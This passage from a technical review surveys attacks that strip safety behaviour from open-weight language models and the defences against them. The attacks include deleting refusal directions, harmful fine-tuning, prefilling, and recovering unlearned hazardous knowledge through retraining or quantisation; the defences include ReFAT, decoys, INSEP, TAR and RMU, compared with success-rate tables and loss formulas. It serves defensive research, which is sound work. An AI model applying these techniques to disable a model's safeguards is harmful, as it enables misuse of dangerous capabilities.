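They also reported that stronger attacks could defeat the defence, as could harmful training data from a different source. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakened it too. After harmless training on one of five datasets, an attack raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training. The undefended model reached 0.67 under the same conditions, so most of the protection remained.

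### The same attack with a different shuffle

Qi and colleagues found that the protection was much less reliable than those results suggested. They repeated the original attacks on the published defended model with the same code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had always used a fixed order.

Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their scores correctly but had seen only one possible outcome of an attack whose results vary a great deal. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

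Average results can therefore mislead a developer about security, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in five, ten attempts give him about a 90% chance of at least one success. The average is more informative about the different risk faced by a law firm that trains its model once.

Qi and colleagues also trained the defended model on just 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers, and it regained much of its ability to answer harmful questions. This conflicts with the earlier report by Rosati and colleagues that their defence could withstand similar training. Qi and colleagues ran each of their tests five times. Their result shows that an attacker does not need harmful data. However, one set of examples gave the assistant a different identity, and the other came from research on harmless data that weakens safeguards,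 so a typical fine-tune might not do the same damage.

The recovery also casts doubt on whether the defence removes harmful information. Training on harmless examples could not have retaught the model that information, so much of it must have remained in the model. Unlearning has the same problem. Rosati and colleagues had trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful text from the model's activations, and it did worse on the defended model. They took this as evidence that the defence had removed information. As with the edits that Glass and colleagues measured, the model's behaviour could still revert even though an internal measurement suggested that the change had lasted.

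### Protection against accidents but not attacks

More recent tests have compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over many settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a benchmark of general ability by more than 10%. They needed this limit because careless training can make a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful. Without the limit, the most harmful version of one model scored 18% on the benchmark, down from 59%.

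The study scores answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. Plain circuit breakers were not among the defences that Hossain and colleagues singled out as partial exceptions. An extension of circuit breakers called CRL, which trains the model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart, did better in one respect:

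| Llama-3-8B | Average after fine-tuning on harmless data | Average after malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an added defence | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| With CRL | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

CRL reduced the harm from training on harmless data by about a quarter, but made no difference to the average malicious attack. A deployer who expects well-meaning users might still want it, but could not honestly describe it as protection against misuse.

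Even the figures for harmless data come from an unusually bad case, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most damage. A law firm would choose settings that made the model better at reading contracts, so ordinary users may see less harm than these scores suggest, with or without CRL.

Larger models do not seem to be safer. In a preliminary test, one form of malicious fine-tuning produced a score of 0.93 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.83 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

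A safeguard that survives malicious fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model secure. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both found that safeguards built to resist such fine-tuning can fail against simpler methods that require no training, including deleting the refusal direction.

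## Can a model be trained to resist tampering?

Training can make a model resist one kind of tampering, but no published defence holds against every attack that researchers have tried. A model that keeps refusing harmful requests after someone deletes its refusal direction can still comply after harmful fine-tuning, and a model trained to resist fine-tuning can comply once its refusal direction is deleted. A developer has to defend against every attack because a misuser needs only one that works on their copy of the model.

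### Practising refusal without the direction

Deleting a direction works as an attack because the model depends on that direction to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tried to end this dependence with a method called ReFAT. They fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, but for a random share of the requests they also remove the refusal direction from the activations. The model then has to learn to refuse without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they estimate it again every few steps. Training minimises

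loss = p × (error on refusals, direction removed) + (1 − p) × (error on refusals, direction intact) + (error on helpful answers)

where p is the probability of removal. The last term keeps the model useful on harmless requests.

The model can learn this because harmful and harmless requests still differ along other directions, and the training rewards it for using those differences.

The table shows attack success rates after Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction. The middle column is for models they trained on the same refusals without removing the direction during training.

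| Model | No added training | Refusal training only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In the Llama and Mistral models, most of the protection came from training with the direction removed. In Gemma, the extra refusal examples accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than a point in all three models.

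Yu and colleagues also found that some jailbreak prompts still got past the protection when they pushed the model into another language or slang. The researchers had estimated the direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

Young describes a related method, DeepRefusal, which fine-tunes a model while randomly ablating the refusal direction, so that the model learns to recover its refusal behavior. The method cut attack success by about 95%.

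### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and sound alike, which may be why a single direction captures them so well. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues, who also developed the refusal-strengthening edit described earlier, trained models to give longer refusals. Each contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They aimed to spread the refusal signal over many tokens, so that deleting one direction removes less of it.

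Three models trained to resist abliteration refused every harmful test request before the edit. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7% of them, Qwen2.5-3B refused 90.9% and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 96.7%. According to Young, the same edit reduced refusals in ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points.

Abliteration also damaged some of the trained models. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 26.7 to 49.5 in the smallest one. This damage helps the defender because the attacker ends up with a worse model. But the study tested only one kind of attack and didn't compare the method with other defences, so it does not show how longer refusals would hold up against a more persistent attacker.

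### Safety from the start of training

Developers could also build safety into pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on different data. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier rated safe. The other four also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, and some of these added labels marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or both.

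The version with every measure lost the fewest refusals when the researchers removed a direction. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused harmful requests most often before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either labels or examples of refusals reduced this loss. A model's refusal rate before an edit is therefore a poor guide to how many of its refusals will survive.

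Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining safety measures spreads safety cues through the model. Their results are consistent with this, but they counted refusals and did not measure how widely the cues had spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but their comparison did not test this, because none of the six versions had refusal examples as its only safety measure.

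The attack may also have been weak. The researchers subtracted each prompt set's average before looking for the main direction of variation. As described, this step removes the difference between the two averages, which most other studies use as the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports a 90.7% attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using an ordinary difference in means, whereas the attack in this test removed no refusals from a model in the same family. The test also used just 50 harmful prompts per model, so its ranking of the six versions is only suggestive.

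### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Muhamed and colleagues ran that test while developing a different kind of defence. Instead of changing how the model refuses, they add a false signal that misleads anyone who tries to locate the refusal direction. They pick a few neurons that contribute little to the model and rewrite their weights. Each rewritten neuron reads the refusal component a and writes along a decoy direction u, perpendicular to refusal. For clearly positive values of a, its output is approximately

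decoy = c·a²·u

where c sets the strength. Squaring makes the decoy much larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

In the toy model, the harmful request has a refusal component of 7 and the harmless one has a component of 2. With c = 1, the decoy adds 49 along u to the harmful request and 4 to the harmless one. The two requests now differ by 5 along the refusal direction and by 45 along the decoy direction u, so a difference in means points almost entirely along u.

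Misdirecting the estimate is not always enough. In this example, the estimate still tilts slightly towards refusal, and the harmful request has a very large component along it. Deleting that component would reduce the request's refusal component from 7 to about 1.4, below the threshold of 4. The decoy therefore needs tuning. Muhamed and colleagues simulate the attack and adjust the decoy so that the attack changes the model's output as little as possible. Attack success on Llama-3-8B was 72.3% with random perpendicular decoys and 1.8% with tuned ones.

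They then compared their method with published versions of other defences. The automated search in the table tries many edits to the weights and reports the most successful. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence on Llama-3-8B | Attack success, plain deletion | Attack success, automated search | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
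| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

ReFAT defended well against the attack used in its training, but had almost no effect on the automated search. RepBend, which reshapes a model's activations through fine-tuning, withstood the search best. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that such training spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it harder to remove.

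Repeating the attack made it more successful against all of these defences. In each round, the attacker estimated a new direction from the edited model and deleted it too. Over eight rounds, the highest attack success rate was 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT and 65% against a version of the decoy defence designed for repeated attacks.

Adding decoys takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, so a developer could easily do it before every release. Decoys are much less useful to a deployer who adds them to a model she has downloaded, because an attacker can download the same original, which Muhamed and colleagues assume he cannot get. They also assume that he does no fine-tuning.

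### Hiding the difference between requests

A more thorough approach is to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless requests have similar components along the estimated refusal direction. They measure how far apart the two sets are with

separability = (difference between the average components)² / (sum of the two variances)

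In the toy model, where each set has a variance of 1, this is (7 − 2)² / 2 = 12.5. Training lowers this value while rewarding the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. At each step, a search picks the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart, so that training concentrates on the remaining differences.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored harm on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain deletion produced a harm score of 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 with no defence, while an automated search produced 0.17 with INSEP and 0.85 with no defence. INSEP also had the best average result across the eight models on a combined measure of safety and usefulness.

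INSEP's own developers made the comparison, and the attacks mostly estimated the direction from prompts similar to those in INSEP's training data. The model also still represents the two kinds of request differently after training, because a direction calculated another way could separate them even though the usual one no longer could. An attacker who adapted his method to the defended model might therefore do better. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that optimised a new direction on that model.

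Their results for rival defences are useful whatever one thinks of INSEP. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT lowered the harm score after plain deletion only from 0.80 to 0.73, although it had worked well on the three models in its own paper. Some defended models had very low harm scores but no longer worked properly. Two of them would have ranked near the top on harm alone, but one (harm score 0.003) refused 86% of harmless requests, and the other (0.007) gave direct answers only 17% of the time.

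### Attacks that need no direction

A decoy protects a model only from someone who estimates a direction. The optimisation-based method in Young's comparison skips that step and makes the model process harmful prompts like harmless ones. It could therefore suppress both the decoy and the real refusal signal without having to tell them apart. Young warns that defences built around direction estimates may become less useful for this reason.

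Neither Muhamed's group nor Brugere's tested their defence against this method, and the automated searches in both studies still delete a direction. But plain deletion and the optimisation-based edit can have very different effects even on a model without a decoy. The newer Gemma model that Young tested kept nearly all its refusals after the first and almost none after the second.

ReFAT and longer refusals are more likely to withstand tampering than methods that hide refusal, because they are designed to keep refusal working after an attack. But an attack that changes everything distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones might also remove the backup signals.

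Prefilling also needs no direction. The attacker writes a compliant opening to the model's answer, and the model continues from it. On Qwen2.5-7B, this produced a harm score of 0.10 with no defence but 0.53 with ReFAT, so protecting a model from one attack can leave it more exposed to another. With INSEP the score was 0.02, but INSEP's training includes resisting such openings.

Harmful fine-tuning got past all seven defences in a small test by Brugere and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 training steps, the defended models had harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79, and four of them did worse than the undefended model, which scored 0.73. The researchers left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish between the defences.

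### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Other researchers design defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates attacks during training. At each stage, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, and checks whether it still refuses. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage.

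If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

loss = average over attacks of R(attack(θ)) + λ × (error on harmless text + |h − h₀|²)

R is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second part preserves the model's ordinary abilities by penalising mistakes on harmless text and changes in the model's activations on that text from their original values h₀. The factor λ sets the weight of this second part.

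SEAM, by Wang and colleagues (2025), lets the attack go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces error on the training data, which is opposite to the gradient. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers, g₁, points opposite to the gradient for harmless text, g₂:

loss = cos(g₁, g₂) − log(error on harmful answers) + λ × (error on refusals)

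The first term is lowest, at −1, when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, with g₁ = (3, 4) and g₂ = (−3, −4). A small step that lowers the error on harmful answers then raises the error on harmless text by the same amount. Someone trying to misuse the model should end up with one that is willing to help but no longer able to. The second term makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, and the third keeps it refusing.

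Both methods assume that the attacker trains the model. Deleting a direction uses no gradients and no harmful answers, so neither formula prepares the model for it.

### Deleting the direction anyway

Kuo and colleagues tested this weakness on Llama-3.1-8B. On three benchmarks, the SEAM model answered at most 2% of harmful requests before any attack. After direction removal, attack success was 73% to 96%, compared with 85% to 97% for the model without an added defence, so SEAM gave little protection against this attack. TAR did better, with attack success of 26% to 62%.

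These rates assume a very persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A misuser could do the same by keeping several versions and choosing among their answers. But each edited model might fall short of the reported rate on its own, so the figures are not directly comparable with results for one abliterated model.

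A smaller search was often enough. Kuo and colleagues used separate prompts to choose ten edits in advance and reached success rates of 70% to 96% against SEAM. With only one chosen edit, the success rate was 84% on one benchmark and 8% on another, so a single edit is much less predictable.

TAR's advantage is hard to measure because the paper's tables disagree. For the same full search, they list success rates of 62% and 68% on one benchmark, and 33% and 77% on another. Young cites the paper for success rates of 79% to 98% against fine-tuning defences. Those figures match a separate experiment that used a different judge, in which the success rate against TAR was 83%. Any precise figure for TAR is worth checking against the newest version of the paper. The evidence that TAR is harder to abliterate than SEAM is more consistent, although the success rate against TAR reached 76% on a small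 Gemma model.

Some of TAR's resistance may come from lost ability. The TAR model scored 47.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. A weaker model may produce fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful, even when it does not refuse. Another explanation, from Kuo and colleagues, is that TAR keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in the model's activations.

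### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to direction removal. During training, they simulate deletion in each layer and select the layer where it does the most damage. They then train the model so that its edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers, while the unedited model keeps refusing:

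loss = −γ₁ × log(edited copy's error on harmful answers) + γ₂ × (original's error on refusals)

γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part counts. ReFAT teaches a model to refuse after deletion, whereas ART lowers the chance of a harmful answer without specifying what the edited model should produce instead.

The researchers added ART to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and attacked each by fine-tuning and by direction removal. This experiment used a different judge.

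| Defence | Success of fine-tuning, without ART | With ART | Success of direction removal, without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.8% | 99% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 73.6% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 43.0% | 83% | 67% |

ART alone did not improve resistance to fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall protection, but 67% of harmful requests still succeeded under direction removal, which leaves the model useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

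ART's main drawback is its effect on harmless requests. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised wrongful refusals from 0% to 11%. It also raised them from 3% to 9% in the SEAM version, but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% in the TAR version. ART lowered the plain model's score for how closely its answers matched reference answers by about one point, and slightly raised the scores of the other two.

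Brugere and colleagues found that ART sometimes produced evasive answers. One ART model, asked a harmless question about writing a controversial headline, replied that it did not understand. With ART, harm from plain deletion on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.80 to 0.16, but an automated search raised it to 0.60. The defence therefore works outside its original paper, but mainly against attackers who do not search very hard.

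### Claimed resistance and independent tests

Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the models resist for several hundred steps at most, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, which includes nine attacks, partly to close this gap.

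TAR reduced the worst harm score on Llama-3-8B from 0.88 to 0.76. Even before any attack, it also reduced the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few deployers would accept that loss for a 0.12 reduction in the harm score.

The published TAR model might have been unrepresentative, so Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence resisted all the attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR lowered the average harm of malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

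A further experiment suggests how a developer who tests a defence only against a weak attack could honestly report a large improvement. Hossain and colleagues weakened one fine-tuning attack by limiting its length and making only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. When they restored the full attack, every defended model they tested scored at least 0.82.

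None of TamperBench's nine attacks deletes a refusal direction. Brugere's main comparison includes that kind of attack but leaves out fine-tuning, which TamperBench covers. A developer who wants to know how a model would hold up against real misuse needs to test it against both.

### Can a defence make training too slow?

Many defences against harmful fine-tuning try to slow its convergence rate, the speed at which training approaches its goal, so much that an attacker gives up. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked how far this approach can go. Rosati also led the earlier work on representation noising, so the paper partly examines his own approach.

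They first tested ten earlier defences on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous biology. They retrained each model on the subject at several learning rates and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of test questions correctly. At the lowest rate, the TAR model seemed highly resistant, scoring only 31% after 510 steps. At the four higher rates, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. All the earlier defences failed once the attacker varied the learning rate, so testing at a single rate can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

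The researchers then designed a stronger defence, SpecDef, based on the curvature of the training loss. Suppose the loss for one weight x is (L/2)x², where L is the curvature. Its gradient is Lx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηL)x. The weight gets closer to zero only if η is less than 2/L. With L = 1, any rate below 2 works. With L = 10,000, the rate must be below 0.0002, and a higher rate makes the weight grow with each step. If the curvature is high enough, the only stable rates are too small for training to have any effect.

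SpecDef raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. It multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large number and adds a layer after each matrix that cancels the change. For example, a single weight of 3 could become two weights of 30,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 3. But adding 0.0001 to the second weight would double the output.

With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to retrain the biology model broke it at all five learning rates. Training on harmful answers failed consistently only with a multiplier of one million. Ordinary benchmark scores changed by no more than about one point, so SpecDef avoids the heavy loss of ability seen with TAR.

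An informed attacker can reverse this defense by multiplying each enlarged matrix by the layer that cancels it, which recovers the original. Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack would work even if the developer disguised the change. The attacker can replace a matrix enlarged by a factor M with k matrices, each enlarged by the kth root of M. If M is 10,000 and k is 4, each new matrix has a factor of only 10, and normal training becomes possible again.

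For a model with n layers, this takes at most (k − 1) × n extra layers. This favours the attacker, who needs only one more layer for each original layer to keep the factor at 10 each time the developer makes M ten times larger. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about neural networks, enlarging weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit. The result therefore still applies if the developer disguises the method or moves it to another part of the network.

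They still see a use for slowing training when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, but they conclude that developers need defences based on some other principle to stop a determined misuser. Qi and colleagues similarly distinguished accidental damage from deliberate attack.

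## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge or hide it?

Most unlearning methods hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge by briefly training models on harmless text or by deleting directions from their activations. For some unlearning methods, storing the weights at lower precision is enough to recover it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, but only the original developer can do that, and it has not always worked.

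The question matters because deleting a model's refusals exposes only the knowledge still in the model. If a developer could remove the dangerous knowledge itself, that protection would still work after the refusals were deleted.

### What a low test score can mean

When a model answers questions about dangerous biology no better than chance, the knowledge may be absent, with nothing in the weights that would help anyone recover the answers. It may also be suppressed, meaning the weights still hold the answers but something stops the model from giving them. The model may also be able to relearn the answers quickly if trained on dangerous material. Any model can learn a fact from a text that states it, so relearning is a matter of how much data and computing power a misuser needs.

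Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define absence exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ' be the weights after unlearning. The information is absent only if

I(θ'; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

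A low test score can't show whether unlearning removed dangerous knowledge or hid it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an experiment that redirected the activations of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, while it ran. The model's accuracy on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by less than a point. The experiment did not change the weights, so they still held everything the model had known.

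### Misdirecting the activations

That test is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, though *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) gives a later total of 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is close to dangerous information, so that the test does not help an attacker.

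To check this proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A model with a high score may still be unable to help someone build a weapon, because it might answer questions about the separate facts correctly but be unable to combine them.

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use as a point of comparison. Like circuit-breaker training, it compares the new model's activations h' with the original's activations h, here at one chosen layer. Training minimises

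loss = |h' − c·u|² on hazardous text + α × |h' − h|² on harmless text

Here u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, c sets its size, and α sets how much the harmless text counts. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little useful information. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. An earlier version of the method used a steering direction instead of a random vector. Li and colleagues calculated this direction by taking the model's activations when it was told it was a novice in a subject and subtracting its activations when it was told it was an expert.

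RMU brought scores on hazardous questions close to the 25% that guessing would give:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The loss was larger in subjects close to the dangerous material than the average for general knowledge suggests. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, so a deployer whose users include medical students or security staff would notice the difference.

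Li and colleagues also looked for suppressed knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned one after 2,500. However, they tried only one question from each of the two subjects.

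*The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced RMU, interprets the classifier result as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But it also acknowledges that RMU changes only three layers and so might obscure knowledge more than remove it. The paper's threat model excludes later fine-tuning, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to customers. A developer who publishes the weights can't apply unlearning after other people fine-tune the model.

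### Recovering answers without supplying them

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B in ways that could not have taught it the answers. They compared it with two versions they trained themselves. One was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and the other with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects.

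The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Deleting directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

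Removing weights is an especially strong test because it cannot add facts to a network. When the researchers removed only 0.9% of the weights from a model treated with RMU, its accuracy rose by 24 points, so much of the suppression must have come from those weights.

Łucki and colleagues recovered everything that RMU had hidden by adapting the method that Arditi and colleagues had used to remove refusal. They deleted a separate direction for each layer. The result makes sense given RMU's loss, which moves all hazardous text towards a single vector that an attacker can easily delete. A developer who combined refusal training with this kind of unlearning might therefore lose both safeguards to the same technique.

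All four attacks recovered more dangerous knowledge from the model unlearned with RMU than from the one given ordinary refusal training. NPO resisted the attacks best, which Łucki and colleagues regard as a sign of deeper unlearning. But it also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of its apparent resistance may come from wider damage to the model.

These results can be consistent with the original RMU tests, in which classifiers failed to find the knowledge in the model's activations. Deeb and Roger point out that information can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations, where a classifier could detect it. The earlier jailbreak search may have failed for a different reason. Łucki and colleagues argue that RMU's noise disrupts the standard search method, and their modified version jailbroke the model.

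WMDP records which of four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can recover its score and still write gibberish when asked to explain its answer. Some of the prefixes that worked best on the test did not restore coherent conversation, while others did but produced answers that were often wrong and overconfident. The scores for the prompt attack therefore show that knowledge remained, but they may overstate how much it would help someone trying to misuse the model.

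### Training on some facts to recover others

When a model recalls unlearned facts after fine-tuning, there is usually some doubt about whether the fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or taught the facts again. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a large set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that were as independent as possible, such as the years of major 20th-century events, so that learning some would help little in guessing the others. If accuracy on the remaining fifth rises after retraining, the model must have kept those facts.

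They measured the result with

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

A rate of 1 means that the attacker recovers everything the original model would have known.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using the dates, questions from a general knowledge exam, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case, so most of the information was suppressed rather than removed.

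Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model even when it makes the model nearly useless. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates. So the need to keep the model useful can't be the only reason these methods failed.

They checked the test with invented people and birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached only 31.2% accuracy after retraining on some of them, which confirms that the retraining did not teach it the others. They also built a model known to contain hidden facts, by training the first half of its layers on the birthdays and the second half to suppress them. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%.

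Many other evaluations teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them. This can make unlearning look more effective than it would be on dangerous knowledge, which models mostly learn in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts from a recent fine-tune therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

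A high recovery rate is good evidence that unlearning only hid the knowledge, but a low rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning might hide each fact in a different place in the model, in which case recovering some facts would not recover the others. The test also works poorly for skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into independent facts.

### Sixteen steps of training

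RMU might simply have been a poor method. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran 11 attacks against each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for six of the methods, with a score for conversation from 0 to 1.

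| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The model with circuit breakers would pass an audit that used only prompts, because the best prompt raised its score by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. ELM had the lowest score before any attack, but attacks returned it to the level of the original model. Only TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attacks, prevented attackers from recovering most answers, and that model could barely hold a conversation.

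The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks trained on biology papers, including hazardous ones, so relearning may explain part of the gain. But one step on 64 examples is very little training for relearning a subject, so most of the gain more likely came from knowledge that had been suppressed.

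These attacks are also useful for evaluating models that outsiders cannot modify. Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of the model from different stages of unlearning. On 64 of them, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a confidential prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use a short fine-tune to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract.

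### Rounding can undo unlearning

A user can bring back suppressed knowledge without meaning to. Many people quantise the models they download, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In a simple form of quantisation with N bits,

stored weight = Δ × round(w/Δ),  Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

where Δ is the gap between neighbouring values that the format can store. Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning has changed another weight from 30 to 33. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.6, and the two values become 29.7 and 32.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 25, and both become 25. The 4-bit version of the unlearned model then has the same weight as the 4-bit version of the original, as if the unlearning had never happened.

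Unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard methods, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

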